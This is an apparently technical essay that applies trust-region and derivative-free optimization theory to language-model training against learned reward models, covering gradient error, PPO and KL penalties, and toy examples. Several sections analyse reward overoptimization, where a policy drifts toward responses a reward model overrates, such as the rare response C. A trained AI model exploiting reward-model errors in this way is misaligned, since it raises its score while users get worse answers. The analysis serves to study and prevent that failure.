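The simplest way to get such a surrogate for a design with n variables is to run n + 1 truth checks, one at x and one a short distance away along each of n perpendicular directions. The differences give the slopes. Reusing old truth checks requires fewer new ones, but the points have to be well spread. For example, if three points in a plane lie almost on a line, they give the slope along the line but hardly any information about the slope across it.

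In *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees*, Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun (2026) detect this with Lagrange polynomials, each of which equals 1 at one data point and 0 at the others. If a polynomial grows much larger than 1 somewhere in the trust region, the data provide little information there, and the algorithm replaces the corresponding data point with a new one where the polynomial is largest.

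A low ratio can now mean either that the step was too long or that the surrogate was poor. Suppose that bad data gave the toy problem's surrogate a slope of −2 at x = 0, where the true slope is +2. Every proposed step goes the wrong way. For a step of length s, the predicted gain is 2s, the actual gain is −2s − s², and the ratio is −1 − s/2. As the radius shrinks, the ratio approaches −1 instead of 1, so the algorithm rejects every step. The radius goes to zero and the policy stays at x = 0, even though it could still improve.

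Derivative-free algorithms therefore respond to a step in one of three ways. If the ratio is high enough, and the surrogate's gradient isn't too small compared with the radius, the algorithm accepts the step and enlarges the radius. If the step fails and the surrogate may not be fully linear, the algorithm leaves the radius alone and uses truth checks to improve the surrogate. It cuts the radius only if the step fails and the surrogate is fully linear. Gratton and Vicente (2012), in *A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps*, explain that the surrogate's prediction is valid to first order only in this last case, so only this kind of failure shows that the step was too long.

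The method compares the gradient with the radius because the radius now both limits the step and sets how accurate the surrogate's gradient has to be. Near an optimum the true gradient is small, so the radius must also become small to keep the surrogate's error from exceeding the gradient. Larson and colleagues point out that the radius in these methods goes to zero as the methods converge, which generally doesn't happen when true gradients are available. By the proof above, a failed step with a fully linear surrogate means that the true gradient is at most a constant times the radius, so a small radius reached by this rule is evidence that little first-order improvement remains nearby.

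### A proof that does not depend on the surrogate

Booker and colleagues, who designed the helicopter rotor blade, built their surrogate management framework to allow the surrogate to be arbitrarily bad. The framework restricts designs to a mesh, a regular grid of points, and alternates between two activities.

In the search step, engineers pick a few untested mesh points by any method they like, usually choosing points that the surrogate rates highly. They run the true simulation on these points and refit the surrogate to the results. If any point beats the current design, it replaces that design and another search begins. For the rotor blade, they chose three points at a time because in some runs 60% of the simulations failed to return a value.

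When searching stops finding better points, the algorithm polls by running the true simulation at neighbouring mesh points, in a set of directions chosen so that at least one must lead uphill if the gradient isn't zero. For n variables within fixed bounds, these are the 2n directions forwards and backwards along the axes. The algorithm moves to a neighbour if one is better; otherwise it halves the mesh spacing and continues.

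The theorem assumes that the true objective is continuously differentiable but assumes nothing about the surrogate's accuracy. The proof is short because it doesn't depend on the search step. A bounded mesh has finitely many points and every move is an improvement, so a poll eventually fails and the mesh gets finer, and this happens repeatedly. If polls keep failing on ever finer meshes around some point, no direction from that point leads uphill, so it is stationary. The conclusion is slightly weaker than for trust regions with a strict acceptance rule, since only some limit point of the sequence has to be stationary.

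In the toy problem, polling alone finds the optimum. From x = 0 with a spacing of 2, the neighbours −2 and 2 change the true reward by −8 and 0, so the poll fails. With a spacing of 1, the neighbour at 1 gives a gain of 1, and no later poll improves on it. Polling takes much more computation for the rotor blade, which has 31 variables. A failed poll takes between n and 2n evaluations for n variables, or 31 to 62 full simulations in this case. A good surrogate helps by making polls rare and by choosing which points to try first, since a poll can end at the first improvement.

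Gratton and Vicente combined the two approaches by putting a free search step before each trust-region step. Without a mesh, the search could keep making tiny improvements without ever approaching a stationary point, so a search point is accepted only if it improves the true objective by at least an amount tied to the radius. Under this rule, any surrogate or heuristic may propose points, and the true gradient still comes arbitrarily close to zero. To prove that the gradient converges to zero, they had to keep the search within a fixed multiple of the radius and require the surrogate to be fully linear in that region too, which removes most of the search's freedom.

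### Unreliable surrogates and noisy truth checks

Surrogates fitted to random data can't be fully linear every time. *Convergence of trust-region methods based on probabilistic models* (2013) proves convergence for surrogates that are fully linear with probability at least one half. One half is enough because, when the radius is small compared with the gradient, a good surrogate leads to an accepted step and a larger radius, while a bad one may lead to a rejection and a smaller radius. If good surrogates are at least as common as bad ones, the radius doesn't tend to shrink to zero while the gradient is still large. Bad surrogates waste truth checks but do no lasting damage, because the checks are exact and catch harmful steps.

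*Stochastic Trust Region Methods with Trust Region Radius Depending on Probabilistic Models* (2019) requires the surrogate to have at least a minimum probability of being accurate in each round, given everything that happened in earlier rounds. A surrogate that makes the same mistake in every round doesn't qualify, since its past failures make the next one nearly certain.

Truth checks can also be noisy. Suppose first that each check is wrong by at most e, and that more checking can't reduce the error. A slope estimated from two points a distance h apart can then be wrong by up to Lh/2 + 2e/h, where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes. Moving the points closer together reduces the first term but increases the second. The best spacing, h = 2√(e/L), leaves an error of up to 2√(Le). In the toy problem L is 2, so with e = 0.01 the slope may be wrong by 0.28, enough to misplace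 the optimum by 0.14. With n variables, Chaudhry and colleagues prove convergence only down to a gradient of order √(ne). Making the truth checks a hundred times more accurate lowers this limit by a factor of ten. An accepted step may also make the true objective worse by up to 2e.

If the noise is random with mean zero, averaging can remove it, but the number of judgements needed rises steeply as the gain to be detected shrinks. Suppose a single judgement has a standard deviation of 1. To detect a true gain of 0.1 at two standard errors, a developer needs 800 independent judgements of each policy. For a gain of 0.01, the developer needs 80,000. The gains a trust-region algorithm has to detect shrink with the square of the radius Δ, so the number of judgements per check grows as 1/Δ⁴.

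Using the same random draws for both designs in a comparison, a technique called common random numbers, cancels much of the noise. *Sample complexity and scalability of adaptive-sampling trust-region methods* (2026) combines this technique with surrogates in random subspaces and proves that the total number of evaluations is of order 1/ε⁴, the first such bound for this type of analysis. A rough count without common random numbers gives 1/ε⁶, from 1/ε² rounds of 1/ε⁴ evaluations each. For language models, the nearest equivalent would probably be to judge both policies on the same prompts, though this is an inference. The second part of the same work shows that, with probability one, the number of rounds stays at order 1/ε² apart from a logarithmic factor, so noise mainly increases the number of evaluations per round.

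The convergence conditions can also waste samples. *Sequential test sampling for stochastic derivative-free optimization* (2025) points out that existing conditions require the full prescribed number of samples even when the decision to accept or reject is already obvious.

### How many truth checks it takes

Powell's trust-region methods are among the most effective in practice, but until recently no one had good worst-case bounds on how many function evaluations they need. Chaudhry and Scheinberg showed that these methods can match the best bounds known for other methods that use only function values. The table gives the number of evaluations of the true objective needed to reduce the gradient norm to ε with n variables, ignoring constant factors.

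| How the surrogate gets its data | Truth checks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| n + 1 new checks per round, spaced at the radius | n²/ε² | Chaudhry and Scheinberg |
| Old checks reused, badly placed points replaced | n^1.5 log n/ε² | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| New checks in q random directions per round | nq/ε² on average | Chaudhry and colleagues |

Going from 31 variables to 310 multiplies the three bounds by 100, about 53 and 10, in order. The second row improves on the first partly because Chaudhry and colleagues change one parameter, requiring the surrogate's gradient to be at least √n times the radius before they accept a step, so that each accepted step gains more. If the truth checks are nearly exact, engineers can also place the n + 1 checks √n times closer together, which lowers the first bound to n/ε².

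The last row uses a surrogate that covers only a few randomly chosen directions in each round, so it misses most of the gradient. On average, q random directions out of n capture q/n of the gradient's squared length. Chaudhry and Scheinberg prove that, for q of at least 3, they capture at least a tenth of that average with probability at least 243/443, or about 55%. Because this exceeds one half, the argument about the radius applies. Each round makes less progress but needs only about q checks instead of n, and the reduction in checks outweighs the lost progress. The advantage is less certain in practice because every new subspace needs a new set of starting points, which Chaudhry and colleagues found quite demanding in their experiments.

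These are all worst-case upper bounds. Their constants include the total improvement available and the rate at which the gradient can change, which engineers seldom know. Engineers can therefore use the bounds to see how the worst-case number of simulations scales with n and ε, but not to work out how many simulations to plan for.

### What the theorems do not promise

None of these results guarantees a global optimum. If a low hill lies near the starting point and a higher one lies beyond a valley, the algorithm may climb the low hill, reject every step into the valley, and stop at the top, where the gradient is zero. Larson and colleagues leave global optimization out of their survey because it is much harder. The search step of Booker and colleagues can sample the whole permitted region and may well find the higher hill, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

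The theorems also guarantee little about the early rounds. If the toy problem had started with a radius of 3, the first candidate's true reward would have been three points below the reference policy's. The algorithm would have rejected it, but someone would still have had to produce and judge its responses. If the true reward is measured exactly, the current design never gets worse from one round to the next. This may be worth more to a developer with a small budget than eventual convergence.

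Finally, every proof depends on evaluating the true objective. The trust-region proofs use the true improvement as the numerator of the ratio, and the polls in Booker and colleagues' framework evaluate the true objective directly. Without these evaluations, nothing would shrink the radius or refine the mesh. The guarantee applies only to what the evaluations measure. If a gold model stands in for people, the policy converges to a stationary point of the gold score, and it may have faults that the gold model can't detect.

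## Which conditions of the theorems a learned reward meets

The trust-region theorems require checks against the true objective, a true objective that is bounded and smooth, and surrogates that agree with it closely enough near the current design. For a language model, the design is the policy's parameters, the true objective is the average true reward of the policy's responses, and the surrogate is their average learned reward. The theorems come from engineering and numerical optimization, so applying their conditions to language models is mostly inference.

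### Truth checks

Standard training against a fixed reward model never evaluates the true objective, so the ratio of actual to predicted improvement can't be computed and the theorems don't apply, however accurate the reward model is.

Developers can run truth checks on a few saved checkpoints after training and keep the best one, which limits the damage. In the toy problem, a developer with checkpoints at x = 1, 2 and 3 would keep x = 1, which is the optimum. But choosing among checkpoints can't find a policy that training on the learned reward never reached.

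### Boundedness and smoothness

The conditions on the true objective are easier to meet. Responses have a maximum length and use a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them. Some response therefore has the highest true reward, and the policy's average true reward can't exceed it.

Smoothness may seem doubtful, since changing one word can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But the theorems need smoothness in the policy's parameters, and a small change in the parameters only makes some responses slightly more probable and others slightly less. If all rewards lie between −M and M, differentiating the average twice shows that its curvature is at most

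M × (E‖∇ ln p(y)‖² + E‖∇² ln p(y)‖)

where p is the policy, the derivatives are with respect to its parameters, and the averages are over its responses. The same bound covers the surrogate's curvature if M also limits the learned reward. For long texts the bound may be enormous, because ln p(y) adds up a term for every token, so the theorems may permit only tiny steps. The remaining condition, that each step achieves a fixed fraction of the gain available along the surrogate's gradient, depends on the optimizer and not on the reward.

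### Matching values

First-order consistency requires the learned reward and the true reward to have the same value at the current policy. Comparisons can't ensure this because they leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to a legal prompt without changing its fit to the data.

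This is harmless because the algorithm uses only differences. If both policies answer the same prompts, each prompt's constant appears in both averages and cancels in the predicted gain.

The units of the reward are a more practical problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models in which each annotator has a reliability β, and the chance of preferring the better response depends on β times the gap in reward. Suppose the reward model's annotators have β = 1, and it correctly predicts a gap of two points, so that 88% of them would prefer the better response. Judges with β = 0.5 would prefer it only 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point if β is assumed to be 1. The ratio of measured to predicted gap would then be 0.5, and the radius would not grow, even though the reward model made no mistake. Taking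 the annotators and the truth-check judges from the same pool should avoid this.

A match in value also does not guarantee a match in gradient. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that plan with learned models of their environment, gives a simple counterexample. One action always succeeds and the other always fails, but the learned model predicts the reverse. For a policy that picks each action half the time, the true and predicted success rates are both 50%. The two gradients point in opposite directions, though, so every small step that raises the predicted success rate makes the policy worse.

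### The error in the gradient

The gradient of a policy's average reward has a convenient form. Write R(y) for the true reward of response y and S(y) for its learned reward. The average true reward is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all responses, and only p depends on the parameters. Since ∇p = p∇ ln p, its gradient is E[R(y)∇ ln p(y)]. The same step for S, followed by a subtraction, gives

gradient error = E[(S(y) − R(y)) ∇ ln p(y)]

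The average is over responses from the current policy. ∇ ln p(y) averages to zero, so adding a constant to S does not change this average. The missing constants are therefore harmless here too.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the length of the gradient error by the root-mean-square (RMS) reward error times the RMS length of ∇ ln p, both under the current policy. Subtracting the average error first gives a tighter bound, with the standard deviation of the error in place of its RMS. Zhu and colleagues prove a related bound that uses the mean absolute reward error but requires a fixed limit on the length of ∇ ln p. Their bound also has a term for errors in predicting what happens after each action, which is zero for text because each action only appends a known token.

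In the toy problem, S(y) − R(y) is y² − 1 and ∇ ln p(y) is y − x. The average of their product is 2x, which equals the learned reward's slope, 2, minus the true reward's slope, 2 − 2x. The root-mean-square length of ∇ ln p is 1, so the last two columns below are the two bounds.

| Mean of the policy, x | Gradient error | Standard deviation of reward error | RMS reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
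| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.2 | 10.9 |

A developer who measured the reward error only on the reference policy's responses would find 1.4 at every stage of training. The relevant error is the one on the current policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence limits how far the two errors can differ.

This surrogate is fully linear only around the reference policy, x = 0. Within a distance Δ of that policy, the gradient error is at most 2Δ and the error in the average reward is at most Δ², so both shrink as fast as the definition requires. If the policy moves to x = 1 and the developer keeps the old line, the gradient error at the new centre is 2, whatever the radius. Refitting the line to the current policy's responses brings that error back to zero.

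The gradient error is zero at the centre because the developer fitted the line by least squares, which leaves errors uncorrelated with y on the reference samples, and the gradient of ln p at x = 0 is y. For a language model, the reward error would have to be uncorrelated with the derivative of ln p with respect to each of billions of parameters. By Liu, Shi and Sun's figures, the last layer of a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA would have 4,096 features to work with. The comparison is rough because developers also train the layers below it. Still, nothing in the usual fitting procedure makes the gradient error vanish, even at the policy that supplied the data.

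### When the gradient error does not shrink

Suppose the gradient error at the current policy can be as large as b, whatever the radius. Shortening the steps normally brings the ratio of actual to predicted gain closer to 1, but with this error the ratio's limit depends on the error's direction and size, and may be zero or negative.

Zhu and colleagues derive the improvement a developer can still guarantee. Let h be the length of the surrogate's gradient, and let L be the maximum rate at which the true gradient changes. If h is larger than b, a step of length (h − b)/L along the surrogate's gradient improves the true objective by at least (h − b)²/(2L). If h is no larger than b, no direction guarantees a gain. In the toy problem, L is 2 and the slope at the reference policy is 2. With b = 0.5, a step of 0.75 guarantees a gain of at least 0.56, while the gain at the optimum is 1.

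The surrogate's gradient gets shorter as the policy improves, so its length eventually falls to b and the guarantee ends. Sun and Nocedal (2022), in *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, prove a similar limit for a whole trust-region algorithm. With exact truth checks and typical settings, their proof guarantees progress only while the computed gradient is more than about four times as long as its maximum error.

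Neural networks seem to have an error of this kind. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, trained small networks to approximate 13 standard test functions with 4, 8 or 16 variables. For each of seven radii, they drew new training points inside the region and measured the largest gradient error there, relative to the typical gradient. At a radius of 3.2 the error was 157%, so the network's gradient was useless. The error was 7.5% at a radius of 0.07 and 5.5% at 0.01, whereas a fully linear surrogate's error would have fallen about sevenfold between those two radii. Adding a second hidden layer made the error at the smallest radius slightly worse.

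These networks had far fewer parameters than a reward model, and the functions had nothing to do with text. But the networks learned from new data inside every region, which a fixed reward model doesn't. They also learned from estimates of the true gradient. When Bian and Xie trained on values alone, the share of the network's proposed steps that improved the true objective enough to be accepted fell from 70% to 15%. Comparisons contain no gradients, although comparing two nearly identical responses gives some information about the slope between them.

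### Rejecting bad steps without refitting

The toy problem can show the effect of adding truth checks without changing the reward model. Let each response be a pair of numbers, so that the policy has two means, x and z. The gain in true reward over the reference policy is now (2x − x²) + (2z − z²), which has a maximum of 2 at x = z = 1. The learned reward doesn't depend on the second number, so the predicted gain is still 2x.

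| Round | Current means (x, z) | Proposed means | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | Reject |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | Reject |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1 | −0.25 | Reject |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (1.25, 0) | 0.5 | −0.06 | Reject |

From (1, 0), a step of length s has a ratio of −s/2. This ratio gets closer to zero as the radius shrinks but never becomes positive, so the algorithm rejects every later step. The true reward never falls, which is an advantage over training without checks. But the search stalls at a gain of 1, half of what was available, even though the true reward still has a slope of 2 in the z direction.

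Refitting helps only if the reward model can represent the second number, z. Refitting with x alone gives a flat line at x = 1, so the algorithm stops at (1, 0), short of the optimum. Refitting with both numbers gives a slope of 2 in z, and the next step reaches (1, 1). Booker and colleagues' polling would also find (1, 1), but the number of truth checks in a failed poll grows with the number of parameters, which rules it out for a policy with billions of parameters.

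Bian and Xie observed that rejecting bad steps achieves little on its own when the surrogate's gradient is poor. One version of their solver replaced the gradient estimated from true function values with the surrogate network's gradient, but still accepted a step only if it passed a test on the true objective. No step along the network's gradient passed, and the solver returned to the estimated gradient 678 times. It solved 65 of 117 test problems to high accuracy, compared with 67 without any network and 84 when the solver kept using estimated gradients and the network only proposed extra candidates.

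### The trust region in TRPO and PPO

Reinforcement learning has its own trust regions, but they do not provide this protection. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) replaces that limit with a simpler rule that removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability by more than a certain factor.

Both algorithms solve a different problem. Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so developers draw a batch from a recent policy μ and use it for several updates. By then the policy p has moved on, and the batch no longer represents it. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the surrogate for the gain in average reward as

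L(p) = E[reward(y) × Σ (p(token)/μ(token) − 1)]

where the average is over responses y from μ, the sum runs over the tokens of y, and each probability depends on the text before that token. When p = μ, the surrogate matches the gain in average reward in both value and gradient, so it is first-order consistent. As p moves away, it ignores how the changes at different tokens combine. The trust region keeps that error small.

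The formula uses whatever reward the developer supplies, so if that is a learned reward, the guarantee covers the average learned reward. In the toy problem, a policy could go from x = 0 to x = 3 in 30 steps of 0.1. Each step has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the previous policy and gains exactly the 0.2 points of learned reward that the line predicts. No single step looks suspicious, but by the end the true reward is three points below its starting level. This can happen because the region moves with the policy, so it limits the length of each step but not the total distance.

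For long responses, the error bound can be too large to guarantee an improvement even in the supplied reward. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the classical bound for a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token. The bound is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. The paper's own best bound for this example is 8.2, which is also too large.

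PPO's rule is also only a rough substitute for a limit on divergence. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO cuts the update off, although the probability has risen by less than one percentage point. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 19 percentage points, yet it can stay within the usual limits.

### Low training error and high regret

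*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) proves that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best policy and the policy obtained. The conditions concern the error near the current policy, and a reward model that is accurate in training may not satisfy them everywhere.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

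| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 69.99% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | −1 | 2 |

The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.03. The policy with the highest learned reward always gives C, so its regret is 2, the largest possible. Making C a hundred times rarer cuts the error to 0.003 but leaves the regret at 2.

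The gradient condition almost holds at the start of training. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the gradient error for C's score is only about 0.0003, because the formula weights each reward error by the response's probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors on rare responses hardly affect training for a limited time. The proof covers a simplified policy with exact gradients. The probability below which a response counts as rare enough falls exponentially with the length of training, so errors on rare responses can still do harm later.

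The amount of protection also depends on the optimizer. Best-of-n uses no gradients. With n = 10,000, it has a 63% chance of drawing C at least once, and it always selects C when it does.

Shang and colleagues also show that some reward-model errors help. A policy can stall for a long time on a mediocre response that it already gives often, and a reward model that underrates this response can speed up the improvement in true reward. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient for progress but not necessary. The paper tests measures of reward-model accuracy that account for how much each error harms training. These measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes only weakly.

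### Distance or measured accuracy

When developers have no truth check, they often use the distance from the reference policy to judge how far to trust the reward model. Bian and Xie tested some other warning signs that take little compute, with discouraging results. Over 3,202 iterations of their solver, they recorded several statistics and compared each with the share of the network's proposals that passed a check against the true objective.

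| Statistic | Rank correlation with acceptance |
|---|---|
| Length of the network's gradient relative to the estimated true gradient | −0.49 |
| Acceptance rate in the previous iteration | +0.47 |
| Network's error on its own training data | −0.39 |
| Overlap between successive training sets | −0.10 |
| Spacing of the points along a search line | −0.06 |
| Number of directions that the training data cover | −0.03 |

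The first three predictors, which use true function values in some way, did much better than the last three, which describe only where the data lie and predicted almost nothing. The average acceptance rate was 48% in the quarter of iterations where the network's gradient was shortest relative to the estimated one, and 5% in the quarter where it was longest.

A developer can compute KL divergence, like the geometric statistics, without knowing anything about the true reward. The study therefore gives reason for caution about KL, but only by analogy, because the geometric statistics measure the redundancy and coverage of the data, not distance from it. Distance clearly mattered elsewhere in the study, where the gradient error grew steadily with the radius. A reasonable reading is that distance limits how wrong a surrogate is likely to be but is a poor guide to how wrong it is at a particular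 point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that different optimizers overoptimize at very different KL divergences.

The derivation of the gradient error suggests measuring the reward error on fresh responses from the current policy instead. Human judgements of a few hundred such responses would give an estimate, though the sample could easily miss a response as rare as C.

Even a good warning sign may not be worth acting on. Bian and Xie found that skipping the network whenever its gradient looked too long made their solver worse or left it unchanged, because testing a bad proposal took only one function evaluation. A truth check on a language model may take hundreds of human judgements, so a warning that prevents a wasted check would be more useful there.

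### Noisy judges and mistaken judges

Truth checks for language models ultimately depend on people, who can be inconsistent or consistently wrong. Inconsistency is the smaller problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the estimated gradient correct on average in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The formula for the gradient error gives the same result, since noise that averages to zero for every response contributes nothing to the error. The noise does add variance, which falls as the developer samples more responses.

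This applies to noise that is new each time the reward is evaluated. A reward model trained once on noisy comparisons gives a response the same score every time, so the annotators' noise becomes a fixed error. Collecting more comparisons reduces this error, but sampling more responses from the policy doesn't.

Noise in the truth checks affects the ratio test most when the steps are short. To correct for this, Sun and Nocedal add the same allowance for noise to the measured and predicted gains before dividing the first by the second. Suppose each check is wrong by at most 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.02 and the measured gain is −0.005. The ordinary ratio is −0.25, so the algorithm rejects the step and shrinks the radius. With their typical allowance of four times the maximum error, the ratio is 0.035/0.06 = 0.58, so the algorithm accepts the step. The drawbacks are that it may accept some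 steps that make the true objective slightly worse, and that the developer has to know how large the errors can be.

Collecting more judgements per check may help more than refining the acceptance test. In Bian and Xie's simulation of a warehouse's stock, averaging ten runs per evaluation instead of one lowered the final cost by about 13 units, where the starting cost was around 220. Adding a margin for statistical error to the acceptance test made no detectable difference. But detecting smaller gains still takes many more judgements, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. By their formula, detecting a difference of 1% of the reward at stake, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes at least about 1,700 samples.

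Averaging does not remove mistakes that judges share. Suppose the judges in the original toy problem overrate high values of y by one point per unit. The reward they report is 3y − y², and a trust-region algorithm with regular refitting converges to x = 1.5, where the true gain is 0.75 instead of 1. If they overrate by two points per unit, it converges to x = 2, where the true gain is zero. Neither the ratios nor the final gradient would reveal the mistake.

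Judges also disagree with one another. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that fitting one reward to annotators with different values and abilities can bias the estimate, and that developers first have to decide whether they want an average, a separate reward for each group, or something else. That choice determines which objective the truth checks should measure.

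## KL penalties towards a fixed reference policy

In place of truth checks, most developers restrain the policy with a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

E[S(y)] − β KL(p‖q)

Here S(y) is the learned reward of response y, p is the policy, q is the fixed reference policy, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. In the usual implementation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model scores the finished response, and the penalty for each token is β times the difference between the log probabilities that the two policies assign to it.

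### The best policy for a given β

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple formula. Multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(S(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one:

p*(y) = q(y) exp(S(y)/β) / Z

To check this, rearrange the formula to give S(y) = β ln Z + β ln[p*(y)/q(y)] and substitute it into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

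E[S(y)] − β KL(p‖q) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is zero when p = p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the only maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

The three-response example from the previous section shows how β works. The true and learned rewards are both 1 for response A and both 0 for response B. The rare response C has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 2.

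| β | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 69.99% | 0.01% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0.05% | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 93.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 12.0% | 0.001% | 88.0% | −0.76 |

The odds of C against A are exp(1/β)/3,000. Because C is rare under the reference policy, it stays less likely than A while β is large, but it becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.125. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that only a response with zero reference probability is ruled out at every β. Language models give almost every text some probability.

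*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, exp(S(y)/β) is the evidence about each response, and p* is the posterior. The update is modest when β is large. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that setting β near zero amounts to treating the learned reward as almost certain.

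This reading gives a reason for a penalty even if the reward model is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the top-scoring response to each prompt, and Korbak and colleagues cite many experiments in which maximizing reward made text less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. The reading is less helpful about errors in the reward model, because its posterior is a distribution over responses that assumes the learned reward is correct, whereas the posterior mean discussed earlier averages over what the true reward might be. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the reading offers limited guidance on choosing training settings.

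### A penalty or a budget

A developer could instead fix a KL budget K and maximize the learned reward among policies that stay within it. For a single prompt, the two methods give the same set of policies. Suppose p*, the best policy for some β, has a KL divergence of K. A policy with a higher learned reward and no more divergence would score higher than p* on the penalized objective. No policy can, because p* maximizes that objective, so p* is also the best policy within the budget. As β falls, the divergence of p* rises continuously from zero to that of a policy that gives only top-scoring responses, so every budget in between has a matching β.

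*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the KL divergence from the reference policy separately for each prompt. β is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, the rate at which the learned reward would rise if the limit were raised slightly. Aouad and colleagues instead limit the average divergence over prompts. Using a single β for all prompts corresponds to limiting the average, and prompts whose responses differ most in score then account for more of the divergence.

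The choice between a KL penalty and a KL budget matters in practice when the scale of the scores changes. Doubling every score doesn't change the best policy within a budget, but it affects a penalized policy in the same way as halving β. A β that worked with one reward model may therefore be too weak for the next. According to Kwa and colleagues, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which in effect turns the penalty back into a budget.

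### Choosing β in the toy problem

In the original toy problem, the reference policy is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned reward is 2y − 1. Multiplying the normal density by exp(2y/β) moves its mean to 2/β and leaves its variance at 1.

| β | Mean, 2/β | KL divergence (nats) | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +1 | +0.75 |
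| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | +8 | −8 |

No β does better than 2. As before, this cannot be detected from the learned reward. It cannot be detected from the penalized objective either, because the gain in that objective at the optimum is 2/β, which keeps rising as β falls.

The right β also depends on how wrong the reward model is. If the developer had fitted a quadratic and recovered the true reward exactly, a smaller β would always be better. The optimal policy under the penalty would have mean 2/(2 + β) and variance β/(2 + β), so β = 2, the ideal setting for the straight line, would gain only 1.25 of the available 2 points.

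*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in a related setting, a developer can't find the right β by logging more of what happens in training. In that setting, an automatic check accepts every correct response and may also accept wrong ones. The proof compares a case in which every accepted response is correct with a case in which some are wrong. The check accepts the same responses in both, so the complete training record, including every probability and gradient, has the same distribution, and no algorithm that uses only this record can tell the cases apart.

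A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses. The same argument should hold for a fixed reward model, because its scores don't change with the true reward, but this extension is an inference. The result is worst-case, so a penalty may still work well on a particular task. Truth checks supply the information that the record lacks.

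A small divergence from the reference policy limits how common errors can become. If the reference policy makes some kind of error 0.1% of the time, a policy within 0.5 nats of it makes that error at most about 13% of the time. At 6.9 nats, the policy could make that error every time.

### Why the penalty is not a trust region

The KL term penalizes distance from a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training. It is often called a "trust-region penalty", as in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but a trust region moves with every accepted step and so can reach an optimum at any distance. If the toy problem's true reward were highest at y = 10 instead of y = 1, with the same curvature, a policy with β = 2 and a perfect reward model would stop at a mean of 5, and further training would not bring it closer to 10.

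KL penalties also lack the ratio test. In the toy problem, the ratio would be 0.5, 0 and −1 for the policies with β = 2, 1 and 0.5, so one truth check on each policy would show which to keep. A developer who fixes β in advance never computes the ratio. Adjusting β to reach a KL target doesn't fix this, because the target is itself a guess about where the learned reward stops being reliable.

### Whether the penalty improves on early stopping

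Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in their gold-model experiment, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Across different penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier on the same curve, so they compare its effect to early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalized runs reached a higher learned reward but no measurably higher gold score. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

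The formula for p* suggests an explanation, though they don't offer it. A penalized policy is supposed to gain as much learned reward as possible per nat of KL divergence, and some of the reward that requires the least divergence comes from the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO limits how much each update changes the policy, which also slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. They don't know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

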